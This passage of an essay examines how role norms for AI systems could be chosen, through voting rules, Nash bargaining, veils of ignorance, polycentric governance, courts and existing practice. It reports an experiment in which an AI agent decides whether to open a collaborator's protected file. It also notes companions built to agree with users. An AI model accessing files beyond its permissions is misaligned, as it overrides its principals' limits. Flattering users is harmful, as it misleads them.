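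One advantage of the Nash product over adding scores is that nobody has to decide how the patients' units compare with the payers'. Measuring the patients' gains in units ten times smaller multiplies every product by ten, which leaves the order unchanged. But the Nash product is still a formula for turning many people's preferences into one ranking. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote that describes mutual benefit as resting on preferences or welfare, "perhaps aggregated in some nonstandard way". Contractualists could use another standard, such as what nobody can reasonably reject, but it would be much harder to calculate.

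### Not knowing which side you will be on

People may find it easier to agree on a procedure if they don't know whom it will favour. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument for constitutions in 1962. Someone who expects to be in the majority on some future votes and the minority on others has a reason to accept a rule that works reasonably well in both positions. People agree unanimously on the rule, which can then let everyday decisions pass with fewer votes. Requiring more votes protects a person from decisions that harm her, but it makes decisions slower and more expensive, so she would weigh the protection against the delay and expense.

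This reply depends on real uncertainty about which position people will end up in. Suppose an insurance executive shares the payers' scores but has a probability p of losing her cover and ending up in the patients' position. Her expected score is 3 + 7p for X and 6 − 2p for Z, so she prefers X to Z if p is above one third. A clinician would prefer X to Y if her chance of ending up in the patients' position were above 10%. Illness could move some people's views that far. But neither an insurance company nor a developer can become a patient, so organisations with a fixed interest in AI roles will still know which option favours them.

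Barberà and Jackson's results suggest the same conclusion. Voters who are equally uncertain all want majority rule, but no quota was stable in the group of five, whose members were uncertain to different degrees.

John Rawls removed the difference by asking what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. If they had a 40% chance of being a patient, a 35% chance of being a clinician and a 25% chance of being a payer, X would have an expected score of 6.5, against 4.15 for Z and 3.75 for Y, so everybody would choose X. But the expected score is a weighted sum of the groups' scores, much like Harsanyi's, and depends on comparing patients' gains with payers' losses. Rawls rejected this use of probabilities and thought people would protect whoever was worst off. That also requires comparing the groups, to identify which is worst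 off.

So organisations still disagree behind the thinner veil, and they agree behind the thicker one because it gives everyone the same information and much the same reasoning. The thicker veil can still be a good way to judge a scheme, but it does not show that patients, clinicians and payers have agreed to one.

### The majority that exploits the minority

Zhi-Xuan's 2022 talk on role-based alignment relied partly on a hypothetical agreement of this sort. In reply to a reader's challenge, Zhi-Xuan said that AI systems should ultimately follow what society would agree to after rational deliberation in which people can justify their demands to one another. Existing democracies only roughly approximate this, but Zhi-Xuan hoped that free expression and equality between participants would lead to moral progress. In the meantime, AI systems could point out conflicts between norms and suggest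 revisions, but would generally need the consent of the relevant human body before acting on new norms.

The reader replied that the negotiation still needed a rule. Under simple majority rule, 60% of the public could align AI with norms that exploit the other 40%. Under a unanimity rule, people would never agree on even one moral judgement, because their values differ and might still differ after any amount of reasonable debate. The reader thought some things would have to count as obviously wrong before the process began, and asked whether societies have settled their norms by deliberation or by force.

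A higher quota only partly solves this problem. If changing a norm takes two thirds of the votes, a 60% majority can't introduce an exploitative norm, but it also can't end one already in force if the other 40% want to keep it.

The veil does better, but it still allows mild exploitation. Suppose an AI lending system's norm would give each person in the majority a gain of 1 and each person in the minority a loss of L. Someone behind the veil with a 60% chance of being in the majority expects 0.6 − 0.4L, so she rejects the norm if L is above 1.5 but accepts the norm if L is 1. Someone who reasoned as Rawls did would probably reject it in both cases.

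Most constitutions protect certain rights from ordinary majorities, much as the reader suggested. For AI roles, this could mean a rule that no lending system may set worse terms because of a borrower's race, even if its stakeholders vote for it. A short list of such rules can still prevent the worst results. But somebody has to write the list before deliberation starts, so deliberation can't be the only source of the norms.

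### Approximating an agreement

Levine and colleagues accept that people can't negotiate every decision an AI system makes. Under their proposal, resource-rational contractualism, the system approximates the agreement people would reach and puts more effort into decisions that warrant it. It might bring real people together, simulate a negotiation between them, or apply a rule that stands in for past agreements. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 pm but every affected neighbour agrees to a late New Year's Eve party, a system that takes the ban's purpose into account could treat the party as an exception.

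The system therefore needs a way to choose its own procedure. One version chooses the mechanism m that maximises

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here xₘ is the arrangement that m produces, Δuᵢ is person i's gain from it compared with having no agreement, and C measures the resources needed to use m, including computation and consultation. The formula uses the expected value, E, because the system is unsure what people want.

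This ends the regress with a calculation, but the designer still has to make choices within it. Suppose a simple rule yields a product of 20 at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation yields 24 at a cost of 8. The rule scores higher, 19 to 16. If the designer measures one person's gains in units ten times smaller, the products become 200 and 240 while the costs stay the same, and the simulation scores higher, 232 to 199. Changing the units doesn't affect which procedure has the higher Nash product, but it can change the ranking once costs are subtracted. The designer also has to decide who counts as one of the n people and what would happen without an agreement.

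Levine and colleagues tested a simpler version by prompting language models in four ways: to give a plain answer, to apply rules, to simulate a bargain, or to choose between rules and bargaining according to the stakes and how unusual the case was. The main test had 120 easy cases, where rules and bargaining gave the same answer, and 120 hard ones, where only breaking a rule would benefit everyone. In one kind of case, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it couldn't reach.

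Applying rules used little computation but often failed on the hard cases. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but used the most computation. Letting the model choose came in between, with the clearest benefit for the smallest model. But the researchers wrote the cases themselves and defined the correct answer as the result of an ideal bargain. The experiment shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning when prompted, though nobody asked the affected people whether they would have agreed.

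A related theory of human moral thinking drew more than two dozen published commentaries in 2026. One suggests extending the theory to AI by centring it on impartial deliberation. This could reduce the problem with baselines, since a patient's lack of alternatives wouldn't weaken her claim to care. But the system would then need an account of what impartial people would conclude, and people who disagree about AI therapy may disagree about that too. Other commentaries discuss animals and future generations, who can't negotiate for themselves, and delegation to legitimate authorities. Delegation is probably the most practical of these ideas for role norms, if people agree on which authority is legitimate.

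### What each procedure gives up

A body that has to choose a role scheme can't wait for the regress to end, but it can at least choose a procedure whose drawbacks it is willing to defend.

| Procedure | What it gives up | Who may benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on one proposal | Comparison of all the schemes at once | Whoever makes the proposal |
| Borda rule | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | People who add options or misreport their rankings |
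| Votes weighted by stakes | Equal votes | Whoever estimates the stakes |
| Two-thirds majority | Equal treatment of change and the status quo | Supporters of the status quo |
| Unanimous agreement | A decision when anyone objects | Whoever does best without an agreement |
| Conferring jurisdictions first | Collective control over the final norms | Whoever receives the widest jurisdiction |
| Choice behind a veil | People's knowledge of their own position | Whoever sets the probabilities or identifies the worst off |
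| Simulated agreement | Actual consent | Whoever builds the simulation |

A ministry can combine several of these procedures. It might use majority voting to decide whether AI may take on a single task, since two options can't produce a cycle, and the Borda rule to choose among three or more complete schemes. It could require a much larger majority to change either rule. People who might lose access to essential care could have a veto over that one matter, which would be more tolerable than giving everyone a veto over everything.

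It could also weaken the status quo by giving each permission an end date. Where wellness support is already legal, a unanimity rule lets payers keep Z and their score of 6. If the law instead barred all AI from mental health care after two years unless the groups agreed on a scheme, and a complete ban were worth 0 to everyone, payers would score 3 points lower by refusing X than by accepting it. Both payers and clinicians would then have a reason to negotiate. But patients would lose their only support as soon as the permission expired, while an insurer could wait a few more months for a better offer.

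## Leaving roles to existing practice instead of a central decision

Perhaps nobody needs to choose a role scheme. The division of medical work among doctors, nurses and pharmacists grew out of statutes, court rulings, hospital policies and habits, without any legislature choosing it from a set of options, and it changes one piece at a time. If AI systems enter roles like these and people adjust the boundaries as disputes arise, a society could end up with a complete role scheme without ever voting on it.

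This is probably the best reply to the worry that preference aggregation returns at a higher level. Patients, clinicians and payers formed a majority cycle because someone asked them to choose among three complete schemes. If nobody asks them to choose, their rankings do no harm.

### Living with disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues develop this reply for AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people live together despite it. Their answer relies on appropriateness, a shared sense of which behaviour suits which situation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues set out this idea at length in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to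 generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

On this theory, norms can form without anyone choosing them. People copy what others do, and they also approve or disapprove of it. Once such approval or disapproval becomes customary across much of a society, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. If parents and teachers routinely complain when an AI tutor mocks a wrong answer, a norm against mockery can develop even if no committee discusses it.

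Norms also depend on the setting. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant, even if both run on the same model. A single system for every setting has to suit the strictest one, which makes it bland everywhere. Leibo and colleagues therefore recommend many specialised systems that can identify their setting, follow the norms of the communities that use them, and keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each decide part of what counts as appropriate, while the company behind the underlying model would maintain its basic safety limits.

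Leibo and colleagues apply Arrow's theorem to a single person. Someone planning a holiday might prefer the beach to the mountains for her health, the mountains to a foreign city for adventure, and the city to the beach for what she would learn. These preferences form a cycle, but people rarely stay stuck in one because the situation usually makes one concern more important than the others. A society could avoid cycles in a similar way. Decisions in a hospital ward, a licensing hearing or an app store involve narrower questions than which role scheme is best, and each setting has its own customary decision-makers. The resulting rules are inconsistent, which is a more serious problem for a patient whose clinic and phone follow different rules about the same symptoms than for someone choosing a holiday.

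Their explanation of why people comply is awkward for role-based alignment. People may obey a rule because they consider the process behind it legitimate, because the state forces them to, because they profit from the system, or out of habit. Any of these motives can keep the peace, but only the first resembles the stakeholder agreement that role-based alignment relies on to justify a role's norms.

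### Several authorities instead of one

Dividing authority this way owes a lot to the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In a polycentric system, several bodies make decisions somewhat independently, and none controls everything. Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers around Valencia, Spain, who have run their own irrigation canals for centuries. The farmers on each canal elect an official, and these officials meet on Thursdays outside the cathedral to judge disputes over water. Ostrom found that such arrangements tend to last where, among other things, everyone knows who may use the resource, users can monitor one another, and they have a cheap way to settle conflicts.

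Several recent proposals extend this idea to AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI governance, and suggests a network may suit the problem better than a hierarchy. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) divides the work among developers, who test and document their models; deploying organisations, which monitor them locally; regulators, who set and enforce standards; and the public, which supplies criticism and democratic pressure.

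The proposal in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the role-based one, which the paper endorses. It would hold an AI tutor to the professional ethics of teaching and an AI mediator to standards of impartiality. Professional bodies and local communities could write their own norms into modules that run on top of a general model. A parent, for example, might buy a homeschooling module from an educational charity. Governments could set broad goals and license private regulators to check whether systems meet them.

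People have tried few of these arrangements at scale, as Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge. The user of an AI assistant also can't see how it treats anyone else, whereas Ostrom's farmers could watch each other's sluice gates. And somebody still has to set the broad goals centrally and decide which regulators to license. That is a much smaller decision than choosing a whole role scheme, but it still gives some people authority over many roles.

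### How occupations win and lose tasks

The sociologist Andrew Abbott explained in *The System of Professions* (1988) how boundaries between jobs move. An occupation has to defend its jurisdiction over a task in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. Boundaries are loosest in the workplace, where busy colleagues take over one another's tasks regardless of the rules. A dispute may end with one occupation in full control, with one working under another, or with the task divided between them. Abbott calls the professions a system because a change in one jurisdiction affects others. For instance, an occupation that loses a task may look for new work in another occupation's jurisdiction.

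Nurse prescribing in England is an example. In the 1980s nurses who visited patients at home often knew which dressings a patient needed but had to find a doctor to sign the prescription. In 1986 a government review recommended letting these nurses prescribe from a limited list. Parliament changed the law in 1992, trials began in 1994, and ministers later widened the list. In 2006, despite objections from the British Medical Association, ministers allowed nurses with the right training to prescribe almost any licensed medicine within their competence.

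Nobody had to rank every possible way of dividing medicine among doctors, nurses and pharmacists, which supports the reply. But Parliament and ministers still made the important decisions, and the process took 20 years. It also depended on favourable conditions. Nurses had organisations to argue for them, doctors and patients could see how well nurses did the work, and somebody had the authority to change the rules.

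AI systems meet these conditions less well. An AI system has no professional body, so the company that sells it argues its case, as Doctronic did in Utah. Clinicians who lose work to the system can complain through their licensing board. Patients whom it would help or harm usually have nobody comparable to speak for them.

### Leaving an arrangement

People can also settle a boundary by moving away from arrangements they dislike. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that if there are many towns with different taxes and services, each household can choose the one that suits it best without winning a vote.

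Leaving roles to existing practice can remove a majority cycle. Suppose 90 families are choosing whether an AI tutor should give hints (A), give solutions (B) or send the student to the teacher (C). Thirty families rank the options A, B, C, thirty rank them B, C, A, and thirty rank them C, A, B. If three schools each adopt a different norm and families can switch freely, every family gets its first choice.

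Now suppose that all 90 families start at the school that gives hints, and each values its first choice at 10, its second at 6 and its third at 1. If switching schools subtracts 3 from that value, the 60 families who prefer another norm will leave. If it subtracts 5, only the 30 who rank hints last will leave. If it subtracts 10, everyone will stay, including those 30.

Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect people in another, but a tutor that helps its students compete for university places affects the other applicants too. Even online, where moving looks easy, people often stay. Leibo and colleagues describe social media users who left large networks for smaller ones with norms that suited them better, and many others who disagreed with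 the people around them but stayed for the audience or the income.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes his political ideal, a framework in which people may found or join communities with almost any internal rules, provided that members can leave. A strict religious school and a permissive one could both exist, each with an AI tutor that suits it. But Nozick accepts that some central authority might have to settle conflicts between communities and enforce the right to leave, and that children need to learn what alternatives exist. So the framework also includes rules that apply to everyone, and people who think some communities shouldn't exist will object to those rules.

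The threat of leaving can restrain whoever is in charge, but mostly in small groups. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model a group of m members who share a fixed cost K equally and let one of them lead. The leader can exploit another member for a gain of d per round. Members are locked in for L rounds, after which an exploited member notices and leaves with probability α. After each round, another follows with probability δ. A departure raises the cost for everyone who remains, including the leader, so exploitation doesn't pay if

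m(m − 1) ≤ αKδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ))

Suppose a group of schools shares an AI tutor that costs 120 per round to run. The leading school can gain 10 per round by tilting the tutor's norms against one other school, and δ is 0.9. If an exploited school always leaves after one round, the leader then pays a higher share of the cost for nine rounds on average. In a group of ten schools, the extra cost totals 12, which is more than the 10 the leader gained. In a group of 11, it totals about 9.8, so the leader still profits from the exploitation.

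| Chance that an exploited school leaves | Rounds before it can leave | Largest group in which exploitation doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 5 |
| 100% | 12 | 2 |

Schools that join also give up control over their tutor. If each school values that control at 90 per round, a group needs at least four schools to be worth joining. With a 10% chance of leaving or a 12-round lock-in, no group is both worth joining and safe from exploitation.

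A developer with millions of users loses almost nothing when one of them leaves, so individual departures give users little protection. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that collective departures, audits, reputation and legal penalties could restrain the leaders of larger groups. In their simulations with 30 AI agents, several competing groups repeatedly formed but didn't last. Agents joined larger groups to save money, leaders exploited them, members left and new groups formed. The simulations are weak evidence about schools or patients, but they suggest that having several centres of authority now doesn't guarantee having them later.

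### Whether courts aggregate preferences

People who have to deal with one another can't always separate. Leibo and colleagues describe a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple can each appeal to norms that their own community accepts, so neither community can settle the matter for both. Societies manage such conflicts through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. Somebody therefore still has to decide between overlapping authorities.

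The US Supreme Court decided a case like this in 2018, *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission*. It ruled seven to two for the baker, on the narrow ground that the state commission had shown hostility towards his religion. The ruling ended that dispute but did not settle when a business may refuse such a request.

A judge in a case like this applies rules to facts. She doesn't choose a role scheme, and she isn't supposed to add up what the baker, the couple and the public want. Leibo and colleagues make a similar point about people who rate AI outputs, who can act more like jurors following instructions than like voters. So the weak reading of "aggregation returns", on which some collective choice among role schemes is necessary, is wrong if it means a choice among complete schemes. But a narrower version still holds, because many of the judge's rules come from legislatures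 that voted on them. Leibo and colleagues themselves write that many conflict-resolution mechanisms "look like collective decision making processes".

The middle reading, that disagreement over outcomes leads to disagreement over schemes, is more plausible. People who expect to lose in one court look for another, and they fight over who appoints the judges, much as Riker's argument about institutions would predict. They do this more in some societies than in others. Courts can settle role boundaries peacefully if most of the losers think the process was fair, which researchers could check by asking them.

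Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a single judge who decides between two parties on legal grounds, because she isn't combining anyone's rankings. A court with several judges must combine their opinions, which creates a related problem. Suppose three judges are deciding whether a company is liable for harm its AI companion did to a user. The law makes the company liable only if the companion was acting as a counsellor and fell below a counsellor's standards.

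| Judge | Acted as a counsellor? | Fell below the standards? | Company liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. It resembles the hospital board's vote on bundled tasks, except that the judges report beliefs rather than preferences. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining such judgments meets a short list of conditions similar to Arrow's. A claim similar to the strong reading can therefore hold even for a court that ignores preferences. The judges can avoid the paradox by voting only on liability, in which case the company wins. But two of the three think the companion was acting as a counsellor, so other developers can't tell from the verdict which role their own companions occupy.

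If judges do have preferences about policy, the order of cases matters too. Suppose their rankings form a cycle over whether to treat AI companions as products, as professionals or as private conversation. If each case compares two of these options and precedent rules out the loser, the option that reaches the court last will win. Whoever sues first can then shape the law for everyone, even though no official chose the order of cases. Real precedents are less binding, because judges can overrule them or find that a new case is different.

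### Where existing practice is a poor guide

Existing roles can carry old injustices. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that coworkers ask women to do unrewarding tasks more often than men, and that women more often volunteer for these tasks and agree to do them. An AI office manager that assigned work according to existing practice would keep asking women to take the minutes, and most staff might find this normal.

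The way developers train AI systems can also reinforce existing power. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that companies decide which answers count as helpful or harmful, and that their models then spread the values of a narrow group. They want communities to have more control over the systems they use, but warn that consultation often doesn't change who has power. About 1,000 Americans helped draft a public constitution for an Anthropic model. According to Peter and Devlin, the company adopted only one of the principles participants voted for in its later models, although it acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own.

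A central decision could be just as biased, since the same powerful groups may draft it. Ordinary people also change unjust norms themselves. Leibo and colleagues mention Rosa Parks, who deliberately broke a norm to weaken it. But ending segregation on the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, also took a year-long boycott and a federal court ruling, so the people whom existing practice treats worst may still need help from an outside authority.

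AI companions are a different problem because no human role is quite like theirs. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, norms between strangers depend on third parties who approve or disapprove, but nobody else is usually present when a user talks to a companion. Companies also have a commercial reason to make companions agree with their users. Leibo and colleagues worry that a user might drift into extremism by exchanging increasingly hateful jokes with a companion that plays along. They suggest that companions represent wider social norms and object gently. Somebody still has to decide which norms those are, because private conversations will not settle it.

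Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, see a more general problem. Lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and each category brings its own rules. In their view, reasoning from familiar categories often works, but none of these properly covers systems that make important decisions about people on a large scale. They would treat such systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and divide power among the four through a polycentric structure with checks and balances. But adopting this structure would require the kind of deliberate choice about the whole system that relying on practice was supposed to avoid.

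AI may also change faster than practice does. Informal norms can shift quickly once enough people expect them to, as happened with smoking in public, but law is often slower, as it was with nurse prescribing. If a developer updates its system several times before a court hears the first dispute, the ruling may concern a product that nobody uses any more.

### Signs that practice is not settling a boundary

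Lawsuits are a normal part of how practice settles boundaries, but when the same question keeps returning to court, that suggests the boundary isn't being settled. In 2023 the US Supreme Court decided that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. In 2024 Colorado's own supreme court dismissed another suit against the baker from the 2018 case, over a cake to celebrate a gender transition, without deciding whether he had to make it. If rulings were settling the boundary, disputes should become rarer or narrower. A regulator could check this for AI roles by counting how many new cases turn on a question that an earlier case was supposed to answer. A lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence that a boundary is settled, because people may not know that an AI system has harmed them.

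Contradictory rules for one system are another warning, although overlapping rules aren't always contradictory. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that US law treats digital assets as property for tax purposes, as commodities under one regulator, and as securities when they meet the legal test for an investment contract. An owner can usually comply with all of these rules. The conflict is more serious if obeying one rule means breaking another, as it would if a health regulator required AI companions to store conversations for safety checks and a privacy regulator required them to delete the same conversations. Neither regulator could overrule the other.

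Relabelling is a third sign, and overlapping authorities make it more tempting. Just as users can leave a system they dislike, a developer can leave a regulator it dislikes by calling its AI therapist a wellness coach. Regulators who want to keep developers might then compete to offer the weakest rules. A regulator could detect relabelling by comparing the system's conversations before and after the new label. If they are much the same, the developer has changed regulators without changing the system's role.

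A legislature that sees these signs could decide just one boundary and leave other roles to existing practice. For example, it could put every system that regularly discusses its users' mental health under one regulator, whatever the developer calls the system.
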